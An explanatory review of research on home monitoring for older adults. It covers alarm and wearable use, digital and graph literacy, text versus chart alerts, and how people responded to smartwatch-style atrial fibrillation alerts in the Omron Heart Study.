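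People with dementia may not know that they have an alarm. *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms* (Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) covers people with dementia living at home in Norway and their family caregivers. After two years, 51 of the 82 people with dementia still in the study had an alarm. Caregivers reported that 24% of the alarms were not in use, while the people with dementia put it at 14%. In a small set of interviews six months earlier, about half of the people with dementia did not know they had an alarm, and nearly half were not wearing it. One wife wore her husband's alarm herself in case he fell and needed help getting up, and in another home the alarm was hanging on the living-room wall.

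Dementia does not always stop someone from calling for help. Vlaeyen, Deschodt and colleagues (2013), in *Fall incidents unraveled*, filmed 26 falls by three women in Belgian assisted living and residential care. The only woman with cognitive impairment had a wireless personal alarm. In 11 of her falls, she needed to call for help and the recording showed whether she did. She used the alarm in nine of those falls, taking a little over two minutes on average. This is only one person, but it suggests some people with dementia can use an alarm if it is within reach.

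### Wearing, charging and staying connected

Newer pendants can call for help without a button press. *Factors Associated with Falls in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a 2024 study of an Italian emergency service, describes devices that use an accelerometer and a gyroscope to detect a fall or a hard impact and then alert a staffed centre. The wearer can talk to the staff through the device or cancel a false alarm. This could help someone who is unconscious or has forgotten the button, but only if they are wearing the pendant.

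Recent figures on how often people wear these pendants are scarce. In *Self-Reported Health, PERS, and Social Care Use in Older Adults* (2025), Zahradka, Chung and colleagues gave fall-detecting pendants to 20 people at high risk of falling. Over six months, the median participant wore the pendant on 68% of days. At that rate, a pendant that detected 90% of falls when worn would detect about 61% of the wearer's falls, assuming falls were equally likely on any day. The real figure could be lower because a "day" of wear may have included hours without the pendant. The study was small, and some of the researchers worked for Best Buy Health, which sells personal emergency response services.

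Watches also need regular charging. In *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues gave US stroke survivors with an average age of about 65 a watch and a phone that together monitored for an irregular heart rhythm. Participants had to keep both charged. They wore the watch on an average of 21 out of 30 days, for about 11.5 hours a day, or roughly a third of all hours in that period. The share wearing it fell from 73% on the first day to 63% on the last.

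Wearing the watch did not guarantee monitoring either. The app sometimes stopped recording, usually because the participant had closed it by accident or the device had switched to power-saving mode. Someone could therefore wear a working watch all day without knowing that the app had stopped recording.

The participants had considerable help from staff, who trained them and ran a telephone hotline. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 43% of the people who received a watch never sent any data, and they credit their own better results to the training and support.

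In the first two weeks of the same trial, the watch system was correct for 92.9% of participants, but it alerted only three of the five whose heart-monitoring patch showed the irregular rhythm. Low wear time may be part of the reason. A high accuracy figure can hide such missed cases when few people have the condition. Here, a watch that never sent an alert would have been correct for 80 of the 85 people analysed, or about 94%.

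Equipment fixed in the home does not have to be worn, but it still needs power and a connection. In the US smart-home study, older buildings had too few electrical outlets, and their brick-and-steel walls interfered with the wireless signal. *What makes AI useful for older adults?* (Green, 2026) describes a report from AARP, a US organisation for older people, that found similar obstacles in other products, including complicated set-up, unclear instructions and homes incompatible with the technology.

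Making products easier to use seems to help. *Interactive interfaces and wearable technologies for enhancing health management among older adults*, a review from December 2025, identified six studies that linked simple navigation, clear feedback and minimal set-up with higher adoption and longer wear. Not all older adults struggle with their devices. More than 80% of the people in *Night Watch*, a 2026 survey about sleep trackers, found theirs easy to use. But nearly half of them were in their fifties and most were highly educated, so the survey is weaker evidence about people in their eighties who did not choose their own sensors.

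### Measuring digital health literacy

Researchers usually measure digital health literacy by asking people to rate themselves. The most common instrument is the eHealth Literacy Scale, or eHEALS, which Norman and Skinner published in 2006. People rate their agreement with eight statements about finding, judging and using health information online, each from 1 to 5, so totals run from 8 to 40. Weist, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring eHealth Literacy in the European Economic Area*, found that 94 of 132 recent European papers used eHEALS.

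There is no agreed score at which someone counts as literate in digital health, so percentages of "literate" older adults from different studies are hard to compare. An older adult who scores 30 would miss the threshold of 32 in *Digital health literacy among older adults in China*, a 2025 survey in which 30% of 1,202 people passed. The same score would be at the top of the "moderate" band in *Factors Associated with e-Health Literacy Among Older Adults in Klang Valley, Malaysia* (2026). It would count as high in the Korean study *Explainable Machine Learning for Assessing Digital Health Literacy in Older Adults* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), which split participants at their median score of 29.

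The scale also covers few of the skills needed to use an alert. *Digital Health Literacy in Elective Open-Heart Surgery Patients*, a 2026 study, points out that it has no questions about using data from apps and wearables, navigating patient portals, or privacy and security. The woman with the mattress sensor could score well because she is good at looking up her medicines, yet not know whether the link in a text message is safe. Norman, Skinner and colleagues updated their definition in 2025 to include using technology safely. Weist and colleagues report that a revised ten-item scale was still unpublished at the time of their review.

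In performance-based tests, people instead complete tasks that a researcher or computer scores, such as searching for the answer to a health question, using a simulated website or judging whether a page is trustworthy. Crocker, Feng and Duncan (2023), in *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy*, found 29 such tests, but 280 of the 313 papers they reviewed relied only on self-ratings. Some instruments combine both approaches. For example, the Digital Health Literacy Instrument has 21 self-rated items and seven performance items, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of E-Health Literacy Research Focuses and Trends*.

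Self-ratings and performance tests of eHealth literacy can give quite different results. In *Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy*, Neter and Brainin (2017) visited 82 Israelis aged 50 and over at home and gave them 15 tasks on a laptop, which took about an hour and a half. A researcher noted which tasks they completed on their own and how much help they needed. Participants' self-ratings on the eHEALS questionnaire had a correlation of 0.34 with their performance, so they accounted for only about 12% of the variation in it.

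People's success rate was 83% for finding information, 73% for understanding it, 63% for judging it and 57% for applying it. An alert usually requires the last three skills, because the information arrives by itself and the recipient has to decide what to do with it. The weaker half of the group needed more than twice as much help as the stronger half with operating the computer and websites, but about the same amount with the health content, so the technology may have been the bigger obstacle for them.

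The unfamiliar laptop may have lowered some scores. But the participants had used the internet for 12 years on average, while only about a third of people in the original representative phone survey used it for health, so older people in general would probably do worse than these participants.

Crocker and colleagues suggest that self-ratings of digital skill are so inaccurate because people mistake fluency for skill. Someone who quickly finds an answer online may not notice that it is a bad one. Recognising a mistake takes much the same ability as avoiding it, so the least skilled people may be the least aware of their errors. People can also underrate themselves. Someone who has used computers for decades may give herself a modest score because she knows what can go wrong.

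A Korean study offers weak evidence that experience with devices makes people more modest about their skills. Park and colleagues gave 30 older people a reading test on a smartphone and surveyed 1,000 others. Those who used more devices did better on the test, but in the survey, people with more devices rated their ability to use them slightly lower once the analysis accounted for other factors. The test sample was small, however, and people with more devices also tended to have higher eHEALS scores.

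Doubts about eHEALS date back to at least 2011, when a Dutch validation study, *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?*, found no significant correlation between scores and age or education and concluded that the scale was not a valid measure of eHealth literacy. The evidence for older adults is still thin. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of eHealth literacy measurement tools in older adults*, screened nearly 15,000 records and found only two suitable studies, both with a high risk of bias. Only one of these, by Neter and Brainin, compared self-ratings with observed performance.

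### How digital literacy relates to use

Many older adults cannot complete the steps that a digital alert requires. In *Health literacy and self-medication among older adults in rural Thailand*, a 2025 survey of 1,461 people, 45% could not use a smartphone. Owning a device does not guarantee the skill to use it. *Identifying Skill and Usability Barriers to Digital Health Tool Use*, a 2026 study, observed 64 older patients at US safety-net clinics, which mainly serve people with low incomes or no insurance. Only 34 could complete more than half of the digital health tasks on their own, and ten could not complete any.

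Low confidence also keeps people out of monitoring programmes. *What is known about digital literacy, digital inclusion*, a 2026 review of research on older surgical patients, describes a study of home monitoring after cancer surgery in which 12 of the 86 people who did not take part gave difficulty with digital devices as their main reason. In another study in the review, 48% of older adults needed help with an online assessment before surgery. Studies that include only people who agreed to monitoring may therefore underestimate how many older adults would be unable to answer an alert.

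*Understanding digital health literacy in later life* found in 2026 that people who use the internet more tend to have higher digital health literacy. But such surveys measure both at the same time, so they can't establish whether practice builds skill or skilled people go online more. The same problem affects the Chinese survey, in which 44% of people whose families had taught them digital health skills passed the threshold, compared with 10% of those with no training. Family teaching may work well, but families may also be more likely to teach relatives who are already interested.

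None of these studies measured whether people with higher literacy answered more monitoring alerts. A practice alert would test more directly than a questionnaire whether a person can respond. An installer could send one to the woman with the mattress sensor and watch whether she hears it, recognises the sender, opens the link and replies. If she doesn't open the link, the installer could ask whether she was unable to or thought it was a scam.

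## How people read charts of health data, and whether words work better

Alerts often link to a chart. Someone who manages to open the chart may still be unable to tell what has changed, and many nurses and care staff have this problem as well as older adults.

### Three levels of graph reading

Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of graph reading. "Reading the data" means finding a value on the chart. "Reading between the data" means comparing values, for instance to spot a trend. "Reading beyond the data" means making an inference or a prediction. *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy* illustrates the levels with a line graph from the standard test. The graph shows how common an invented disease, Adeolitis, was over several years. People have to say what percentage had it in 2000, which period had the greater increase, and what the percentage will probably be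 in 2010.

Now suppose the 82-year-old woman's system also counts how often she gets out of bed at night, and an alert links to a line chart of the past 30 nights. These are the (invented) data:

| Nights | Times out of bed each night | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2.0 |
| 11 to 20 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 6, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2.5 |
| 21 to 30 | 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4.0 |

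The software has trimmed the empty space at the bottom of the chart, so the vertical axis starts at 1 instead of 0.

The simplest task is to read a single value, such as how often she got up on night 15. The correct answer is six, but a reader who assumes the axis starts at zero will count five gridlines up from the bottom and answer five.

She got up twice as often in the last ten nights as in the first ten. But the line averages three gridlines above the bottom at the end of the month and only one at the start, so someone who compares heights instead of values will think the number has tripled. Another common mistake is to focus on the peak at night 15 and conclude that the middle of the month was the worst part. Without that night, the middle period averages 2.1, almost the same as the first ten nights.

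Reading beyond the data means working out what the increase implies. A reader can reasonably infer that something probably changed around night 21 and that somebody should ask her about it. Readers typically err by inferring too much, for example that she has a urinary infection or will be getting up six times a night next month. An infection, a new water tablet, a heatwave or a late cup of tea could each produce the same line.

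This last level is harder in real life than in the test. People can answer the Adeolitis question sensibly by extending the line, but nobody can find the cause of the woman's disturbed nights from the chart alone. So even a perfect test score would not show that someone could interpret her alert.

There is good evidence that people make the mistake about height. Okan, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2016) used eye-tracking to study how people read health charts in *How People with Low and High Graph Literacy Process Health Graphs*. *Misleading graphs in context* reports that, in eye-tracking research, people with low graph literacy rely too much on spatial features, while people with high graph literacy spend longer looking at the axis labels and the numbers on the scale.

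### Measuring graph literacy

The standard test of how well people read health charts is the 13-question scale in *Graph Literacy* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2011). Unlike most measures of digital health literacy, it tests people's skill instead of asking them to rate it. According to *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students*, four questions involve reading the data, four reading between the data and five reading beyond the data. In one question, people see a pie chart of cancer deaths and have to say what percentage are from lung cancer, which means recognising a quarter of a circle as 25%. In the next, they have to add up the slices for three diseases.

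Galesic and Garcia-Retamero gave the test to nationally representative samples of 495 people in Germany and 492 in the United States. Both groups answered about nine of the 13 questions correctly on average, and about a third of people had both low graph literacy and low numeracy. But the samples included only people aged 25 to 69, so the results are weak evidence of how well people in their eighties read charts.

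The full test takes about ten minutes, which is too long for many studies. To shorten it, Galesic and Okan (2013), in *SHORT GRAPH LITERACY SCALE*, gave 51 people the 13 questions and 16 harder ones about complex charts. In some of these charts, features such as bar height conflicted with the labels or scales, much like the trimmed axis in the example above. The researchers kept the four original questions that best predicted scores on the complex charts, independently of numeracy. One question is about a bar chart, one a line chart, one a pie chart and one an icon array, a grid of small symbols with some coloured in to show a risk.

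In the national samples, these four questions predicted understanding of medical graphs as well as all 13 did. *Using the Short Graph Literacy Scale to Predict Precursors of Health Behavior* (Okan, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) also found that, in a more diverse US sample of 835 people, those with higher scores understood risks better.

Four questions give only a rough idea of one person's ability, however. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, the short test had an internal consistency of 0.33, on a scale where 1 means the questions all measure the same thing. The researchers considered this normal for a short test of several different skills. Like eHEALS, the test also has no agreed cutoff, so studies often split participants at the median.

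In *Graph literacy matters*, Durand, Yen and colleagues (2020) used the short test in an online survey of 436 Americans enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme mainly for people with low incomes. The average score was 1.47 out of 4. The median was 1, so even a score of 2 counted as high graph literacy.

Participants also answered nine questions about the risk of cancer returning after different treatments. They saw the same kind of information as a table, a bar chart and an icon array, with three questions about each. On average they answered 5.6 correctly. Graph literacy was associated with overall comprehension, but numeracy and health literacy were not.

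This doesn't prove that graph literacy matters more than numeracy or health literacy. Durand and colleagues tested people's graph literacy, but they asked people to rate their own numeracy and measured health literacy with a single question about confidence in filling in medical forms. About 86% of participants were confident enough to count as having adequate health literacy. An objective test of numeracy might have predicted comprehension much better. Two of the three formats were also charts, so graph literacy was likely to make some difference.

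People understood tables only slightly better than bar charts or icon arrays. They averaged 1.91 correct answers out of three with tables, 1.85 with bar charts and 1.80 with icon arrays, a difference of about four percentage points between the best and worst formats. The participants' average age was 40, and none of the charts showed a change over time. The survey therefore suggests that many adults struggle with charts in general, but it is weaker evidence that a monitoring service should replace its line charts with tables.

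García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer found in a US national sample that visual aids were most useful to people with low numeracy but high graph literacy. The third of people who score low on both are harder to help, because percentages and charts may both mean little to them.

### Older adults reading their own data

Little research has examined how older people read charts of their own health. Backonja, Chi and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization approaches to support healthy aging*, searched for studies of visual displays for people aged 65 and over living in the community. They found six, only three of which were about charts or other displays of health data. In one, older people measured their blood pressure for a week and responded well to a line chart of the results. The participants found icons simple but imprecise, and relied on text for exact values. In another, a ball of light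 became larger or brighter to represent a person's wellbeing, but people found this confusing and had trouble seeing the differences. Most of the six studies had ten or fewer participants.

In the more recent *How do I compare to the other people?*, Caldeira, Nurain and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people in Indiana who lived alone and had motion sensors in their homes for up to two and a half years. Six of them each looked at about 30 charts of the sensor data, mainly showing the time they had spent in the kitchen or outside the home. They were in good health and used the internet every day, and most of the 12 had a degree, so they probably found the charts easier than most older people would.

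They still had many questions. Some were about reading a single value, as when one woman asked whether a mark on a calendar chart meant that she had not gone out at all that day. But the participants were good at noticing unusual days, and all of them suggested explanations. One man was almost sure that his girlfriend had been sitting at his kitchen table working on a book. Another participant checked her calendar and found that a workman had spent whole days in her kitchen replacing the countertops.

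They usually could not confirm their explanations because the data were months or even years old and their calendars were not detailed enough. A monitoring service could largely avoid this problem by asking about an unusual day soon afterwards. This is also a reason not to leave charts for a quarterly review, when nobody will remember why the woman was up six times on night 15.

Participants questioned the data more often when the charts made them look inactive. Caldeira and colleagues believe the participants were often right, since the system sometimes recorded implausibly little time outside, such as an average of two minutes a day. One cause was pets moving around an empty home. Someone who disputes a chart may therefore have understood it correctly.

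People who do not know the resident can easily draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. In *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place*, power readings suggested that a woman called Elizabeth watched television all day, but she left it on for company while she did other things. Even when she was watching, she usually knitted or crocheted.

Many people don't look at their data in the first place. *Deploying In-Home Sensors to Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Robinson, Tefera and colleagues, 2022) describes a University of Missouri project with 33 people whose average age was 79.5. Sensors tracked their walking, their movement between rooms, and their sleep, breathing and heart rate in bed. Participants could get the results from a website or an Amazon Echo Show, a screen that responds to voice commands.

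Over two years, few participants checked their data regularly. The reasons included limited technology skills, lack of interest, poor health and problems with the equipment or internet connection. Clearer charts would not have solved most of these problems. Participants did use the Echo Show for music, the weather and reminders, and said that having the sensors made them feel secure. Many seem to have wanted somebody to watch over them more than they wanted to study the data themselves.

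People may be more interested in charts they make themselves. In *Input Visualizations to Track Health Data by Older Adults*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) gave nine people with several chronic conditions a cork board and a kit of beads, pins, stickers, tape and thread. For two weeks, the participants used these to record whatever aspects of their health they chose. Eight of the nine arranged the board along a time axis, like an ordinary chart. One cut strips of tape so that each inch stood for 2,000 steps, and another used bigger woollen balls for worse nights.

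Participants said the boards helped them see connections. One man with diabetes noticed that eating cake or skipping his pills affected his blood sugar, and said he did not get the same sense of the changes from written numbers. Another participant linked high blood pressure to a family argument. These people had an advantage over anyone who opens a chart from a sensor company, because they had chosen what to record and added each item while they still remembered the day.

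Some people forgot what the beads on their boards stood for, and one board fell apart after its owner rolled it up. Two weeks is too short to establish that an argument raises someone's blood pressure, and the researchers did not check whether the patterns were real. The participants' average age was only 69. Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that older people can't use charts.

### Nurses and care staff

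Professionals also misread charts, especially unfamiliar ones. In *Optimising data visualisation formats for reporting medication-related care quality indicators*, Meulenbroeks, Urwin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 people who worked in Australian residential aged care, mostly personal care workers, nurses and pharmacists. Participants looked at invented data on medicine use in 15 care homes and answered one to three questions about each type of chart.

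| Format | Questions | Staff who interpreted it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | 81% |
| Bar chart | 2 | 79% |
| Line graph | 2 | 71% |
| Star rating | 2 | 67% |
| Box plot | 2 | 53% |
| Funnel plot | 3 | 40% |
| Caterpillar plot | 2 | 38% |

A funnel plot shows each home's rate against its size, with limits that are wider for small homes because their rates vary more by chance. A caterpillar plot shows the homes in rank order, with a line through each point to show how uncertain the rate is. A box plot shows the middle half of the values as a box.

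The percentages are not strictly comparable because it is harder to get three questions right than one. If the questions were independent, someone with an 80% chance of answering each one correctly would have a 64% chance of getting two right and a 51% chance of getting three right. So the funnel plot's disadvantage against the table may be smaller than it looks. But the bar chart and the caterpillar plot had two questions each, and twice as many people understood the bar chart as the caterpillar plot.

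Worryingly, staff did not seem to realise which charts they had misread. They typically rated funnel and caterpillar plots "neutral" for difficulty, the same as tables. A nurse who confidently misreads a chart has no reason to ask a colleague for help.

Even a chart that people understood did not always give them enough information to act on. Most staff said that a home with unusually high medicine use in the bar chart might need investigation, but only 18 of the 42 thought the chart contained enough information to start acting. Some wanted to know the home's size and its residents' needs.

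The survey was small, and another 38 people dropped out before finishing the first set of charts. The charts compared care homes, whereas a monitoring alert is usually about one person. The results are most relevant to systems that add statistical features to their charts, such as a shaded band for a resident's normal range. Staff may need some training before those features help them.

In *Interpretation of Health-Smart Home Data and Implications for Clinical Decision-Making*, Dermody, Cook and Fritz (2025) studied charts much closer to those in a monitoring alert. Fourteen experienced US nurses reviewed data from the homes of three women aged 87 to 92 who lived alone. The charts showed activity, sleep, walking speed, trips from bed to the toilet and time spent in each room. The nurses knew that one woman was having radiotherapy for lung cancer and another had insomnia, but they had no medical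 history for the third.

The nurses found many patterns but had more trouble deciding what the patterns meant. They noticed that the woman with cancer slept badly before her treatment and walked more slowly towards the end of the treatment week, which they attributed to fatigue or pain. But one nurse could not tell whether she was getting up or "just rolling around", and another asked what unit the walking speed was in.

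Nurses can easily go beyond the data when they interpret charts of trips to the toilet. One nurse wrote that the woman with insomnia had an overactive bladder and needed an evaluation. Another asked whether the trips were keeping her awake or she was going to the toilet because she was already awake. A third, who reviewed similar charts for the woman with cancer, recognised that she could not draw a conclusion from them without knowing about changes in the woman's medicines and how much she had been drinking.

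Another nurse asked why the weekly and monthly charts had different baselines. The baseline can change whether a night looks unusual. In the invented data above, four trips out of bed are well above the monthly average of 2.8 but slightly below the average of 4.1 for the last seven nights. A chart that used only the last week as its baseline would make the woman's disturbed sleep look normal.

Dermody and colleagues conclude that the nurses interpreted the data accurately, but they report themes from the nurses' written answers, not how many nurses found the health event in each case. The task took an average of 71 minutes, or about 24 minutes per resident. The nurses spent some of that time writing answers, but a nurse who spent half as long on each of five alerts a day would still need an hour to read the charts.

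The nurses gave bar and line charts better ratings than pie charts. But each type showed different information, so this is weaker evidence about chart types than it seems. The pie charts showed how much time the women spent in each room, which may have been less useful than data on sleep or walking speed. The statistical test also treated each nurse's 11 ratings as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is. The nurses were not enthusiastic about any of the charts. Average scores for the bar charts ranged from 3.6 to 4.6, on a scale where 1 was the best rating and 4 was neutral.

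One possible solution is to test each nurse's graph literacy and present the same evidence as text, a table or a chart to suit them. This could work, but it needs good trials because tailoring takes effort and the short test is imprecise for individuals. Such trials are rare in nursing. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Supporting Nurses' Clinical Decision‐Making* (Mikkonen, Tuunainen and colleagues, 2025) found only eight experimental studies of software that helps nurses make decisions, and only two were randomised. The eight studies met an average of 31% of the reviewers' quality criteria, and one of the randomised trials met none.

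### Turning sensor data into a sentence

A system can interpret part of a chart for people by generating a linguistic summary, a short text that states what changed in the sensor data. Wilbik, Keller and Alexander (2011), at the University of Missouri, wanted to use these summaries to communicate with older people, their families and healthcare providers. Alexander, Wilbik and colleagues (2014) argued that sensors alone may not let people identify trends quickly enough.

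The usual method has two main parts, fuzzy categories and sentence templates. A fuzzy category is one that a value can partly belong to. For example, a designer might define getting out of bed "often" so that the software scores a night with four or more trips as 1, three trips as 0.5, and two or fewer as 0. With a strict cutoff at four, a night with three trips would score 0, and one more trip could change the whole description.

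The software then checks how well a sentence such as "She got up often on most nights" fits the data. It averages the nightly scores and converts the average into a degree of truth:

$$T = \mu_{\text{most}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_{\text{often}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times she got up on night $i$, $n$ is the number of nights, and each $\mu$ is a rule that gives a score between 0 and 1. "Most" is fuzzy too. Suppose its score is 0 for an average of 0.3 or less, then rises in a straight line to 1 at an average of 0.8 and stays at 1 above that.

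Of the last ten nights in the example, eight score 1 and two score 0.5. The average is 0.9, so the sentence is completely true ($T = 1$). For the first ten nights, the average is 0.1 and the sentence is false. The software can compare many possible sentences this way and keep those that are both true and informative.

Finally, it puts the words and numbers into a template. The woman might receive this message: "On most of the last ten nights, you got out of bed more often than usual, about four times a night instead of two."

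With this sentence, she can skip the first two levels of graph reading, which are finding values and comparing them. She also can't be misled by where the axis starts, and a voice assistant could read the sentence aloud. But she still has to work out why she is getting up, and the sentence helps no more with that than the chart did.

The sentence also depends on choices she can't see. If the software had summarised the whole month at once, the average score would have been 0.4 and the degree of truth only 0.2, so it would probably have discarded the sentence and missed the change. The message also leaves out the peak on night 15, which anyone who looked at a chart would see. Leaving it out might be a good thing if she had a visitor that night, but not if she was ill.

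Newer systems can produce longer and more flexible text. For example, *From ‘What’ to ‘How’ and ‘Why’* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies summaries written by a language model to describe older adults' tracking data to relatives who live elsewhere.

A recent experiment suggests that a few words can be as effective as a more elaborate display. In *The effect of adding visual summaries to data visualizations on patient judgments*, 117 people with high blood pressure looked at graphs of invented patients' readings. Each graph came with the patient's average and a short note on whether that average was at or above the goal. Some versions added a traffic light, and others a coloured scale running from normal to dangerous.

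The additions made almost no difference. When the patient's blood pressure was too high, people's average rating of how well it was controlled was 36 out of 100 in all three versions. When it was under control, the averages ranged from 72 to 74. The researchers had expected the coloured displays to be especially useful to people with low graph literacy, but found no sign of this.

The experiment suggests that once a chart has a clear sentence next to it, designers may gain little by adding more colours and symbols. It does not show that text can replace a chart, because everyone saw the graph as well. Earlier research described in the paper gives a good reason to include the sentence, because people with the lowest graph literacy could not reliably distinguish controlled from uncontrolled blood pressure, even on a chart with a smoothed line to make the trend clearer.

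### The Missouri comparison

*Enhancing Eldercare* (2025) compares text with charts in a working alert system. Researchers at the University of Missouri followed alerts for 110 older adults in seven facilities throughout 2019. Clinicians received the alerts by email. Standard alerts required them to interpret charts of the sensor data, while linguistic alerts summarised the trend in words. The researchers counted how often clinicians clicked from the emails to the charts. They also surveyed the clinicians before and after training on the systems.

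Clinicians strongly preferred the linguistic alerts and clicked through from them significantly less often. The researchers conclude that the summaries made nursing more efficient and reduced workload.

The preference is believable, and it matters because nurses are more likely to keep using a system they like. The drop in clicks is harder to interpret. It was almost inevitable, since clinicians who received the standard alert had little choice but to open the chart to find out what had happened. It would be more useful to know whether they made equally good decisions without opening it.

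A click-through rate does not show whether nurses open the charts that matter. Suppose that they receive 100 linguistic alerts and open the charts for 30 of them, a rate of 30%. In 20 of the 100 cases, the chart would change their decision, perhaps because it shows that a sensor was disconnected for three nights. If nurses can tell from the text which alerts look odd, they may open all 20 of those charts and avoid 70 unnecessary clicks. If the text gives no hint of a problem and they choose charts at random, they will see only about six of the 20.

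So fewer clicks may mean that nurses needed the charts less, or that they checked less. Both could be true of the same nurse, who might save time on most alerts and occasionally miss a faulty one. The risk depends on how often the summaries are wrong or leave out something important, which click counts cannot measure.

Clinicians acknowledged that the system could help them act before a resident's health declined, but *Enhancing Eldercare* leaves the system's direct effect on health outcomes to further research. The paper also notes that the limited range of participants and the timing of the survey after training make the findings harder to generalise.

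A fairly cheap follow-up study could test the researchers' explanation. A second nurse could review the charts for a random sample of alerts that the first nurse had handled from the text alone, without knowing what the first had decided. If the two nearly always agreed, the first nurse would have saved time by not opening the charts. If the second nurse often found a displaced sensor or a sudden change that the text had left out, the summaries would need to mention such problems, or prompt nurses to open the chart when the data looked unreliable.

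## How older adults decide whether to believe an alert and act on it

Someone who understands an alert still has to decide whether it is true and worth acting on. This is especially hard with alerts for atrial fibrillation (AF), because many people with AF feel nothing unusual and may not see why they should go to a doctor. In AF, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly, so blood can pool there and form clots that cause strokes. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* attributes 20% to 30% of strokes to AF and notes that anticoagulants, medicines that reduce clotting, can lower the risk.

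### The Omron Heart Study

*Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026) reports what people in Japan did after receiving an alert at home that they might have atrial fibrillation (AF). The data come from the Omron Heart Study, which enrolled 4,078 people aged 60 and over between April 2022 and July 2023. All took medicine for high blood pressure, and none reported a previous diagnosis of AF. About half joined through an app for Omron's health devices and the rest through a website.

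The study office posted each participant a blood pressure monitor that also records the heart's electrical activity as a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG). Participants took two readings every morning and two every evening for three months. If the software detected a rhythm that looked like atrial fibrillation (AF), the phone app showed "possible AF" and advised the participant to consult a doctor. Call-centre staff phoned people who had taken no readings for three days, but nobody phoned those who had received an alert, because the researchers wanted to see what those people would do on their own.

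Of the 3,820 people with enough data, 1,700 (45%) received at least one alert. Three months later, 399 of these (23.5%) said they had visited a medical institution because of an alert, and 289 (17.0%) had further tests, although the paper's table describes these 289 as people whose doctors recommended tests. Only 175 people gave a usable date for their visit, and their median delay was 28 days.

The month's delay may reflect appointment schedules rather than hesitation. Everyone took blood pressure medicine, so many probably had a regular appointment coming up and could have waited until then to mention the alert. As Kakei and colleagues describe it, the message did not say how soon to go.

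Kakei and colleagues found that some groups were less likely to visit a doctor. They report the differences as odds ratios, where a value below 1 means lower odds of a visit. The ratio was 0.75 for people aged 60 to 64 compared with older participants, 0.73 for people who drank alcohol, 0.69 for people who did not have palpitations (an unpleasant awareness of the heartbeat) in daily life, and 0.51 for people who had none on the day of the alert. If 40% of people with palpitations that day visited a doctor, for example, a ratio of 0.51 would mean that about 25% of people without them did, which is more than half the rate.

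Kakei and colleagues did not ask these groups why they stayed at home, so they can only suggest reasons. People under 65 may have had trouble getting time off work, and drinking may be a marker for other things, such as attitudes to preventive care. The result for age is also a reason not to assume that people trust technology less as they get older. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, a 2026 paper, lists studies with findings in both directions.

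Repeated alerts had a clearer effect. People who received alerts on two consecutive days had 2.2 times the odds of visiting a doctor, and each additional detection on the first day raised the odds by about 25%. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between people, but they suggest that many participants treated a single alert as weak evidence and took repeated alerts more seriously.

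### Was it reasonable to stay at home?

After the three months, three cardiologists independently read each ECG that had triggered an alert, and at least two had to agree that it showed AF. They confirmed AF in only 220 of the 1,700 people, or 13%. Some of the ECGs from the other 87% may have been too poor to interpret.

As with the home sensors in the earlier example, even a good detector can produce this many false alerts. Of about 3,600 people with no confirmed AF, 1,480 (41%) received at least one alert. Someone who took every reading over the three months would have recorded about 360 ECGs. If errors were independent, one false alert in every 680 readings would be enough for 41% of people to get at least one. The real error rate was probably higher, because false alerts tend to cluster in people with other irregular heartbeats.

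At 13%, about eight people would have to see a doctor for each one whose AF the cardiologists confirmed. Whether a visit is worthwhile depends on how burdensome it is and how much finding AF would help. Someone who already has a blood pressure check next week should mention the alert then, but someone who would lose a day's pay to see a doctor might reasonably wait for a second alert.

Waiting for another reading can be a sensible way to test an alert. Suppose that 60% of people with AF would receive another alert the next day, compared with 15% of people without it (both figures are invented). A second alert would raise the chance of AF from 13% to 37%, while a day without one would lower it to about 7%. AF often comes and goes, so a day without an alert would not rule it out.

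Kakei and colleagues calculate that 105 of the 220 people with confirmed AF (48%) still had no clinical diagnosis a year after enrolling. They regard this as a significant missed opportunity because anticoagulants can prevent strokes in people with AF.

The figure of 105 is approximate. The researchers seem to have subtracted the 115 diagnoses that participants reported from the 220 confirmed cases. But anyone who had received an alert could report a diagnosis, so some of the 115 may belong to people outside the 220, in which case more than 105 cases went undiagnosed. On the other hand, 44 of the 220 did not answer the 12-month questionnaire. If all 44 had been diagnosed, the number without a diagnosis could be as low as 61.

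Even 61 would be a lot of people, but it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring a diagnosis, because the researchers did not tell participants what the cardiologists had concluded. People with confirmed AF saw the same "possible AF" message as the 1,480 people without it. Each person could reasonably ignore a 13% chance of having AF, and dozens of real cases would still go undiagnosed. Telling people to trust their alerts more would find some of these cases, but it would also send many more healthy people to the doctor. A cardiologist's reading of the ECG would distinguish the two groups much better.

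It is also uncertain how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues point out in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (2025) that no prospective study has yet shown a benefit from treating AF that a wearable detected. Many people in the large smartwatch studies were too young to have much risk of stroke. The evidence is better for older people. In STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial, researchers invited people aged 75 or 76 to record an ECG twice a day for two weeks, and this reduced a combined measure of strokes, other clots, serious bleeding and deaths. The Omron participants were younger, with an average age of 67, but they all had high blood pressure, which also increases the risk of stroke.

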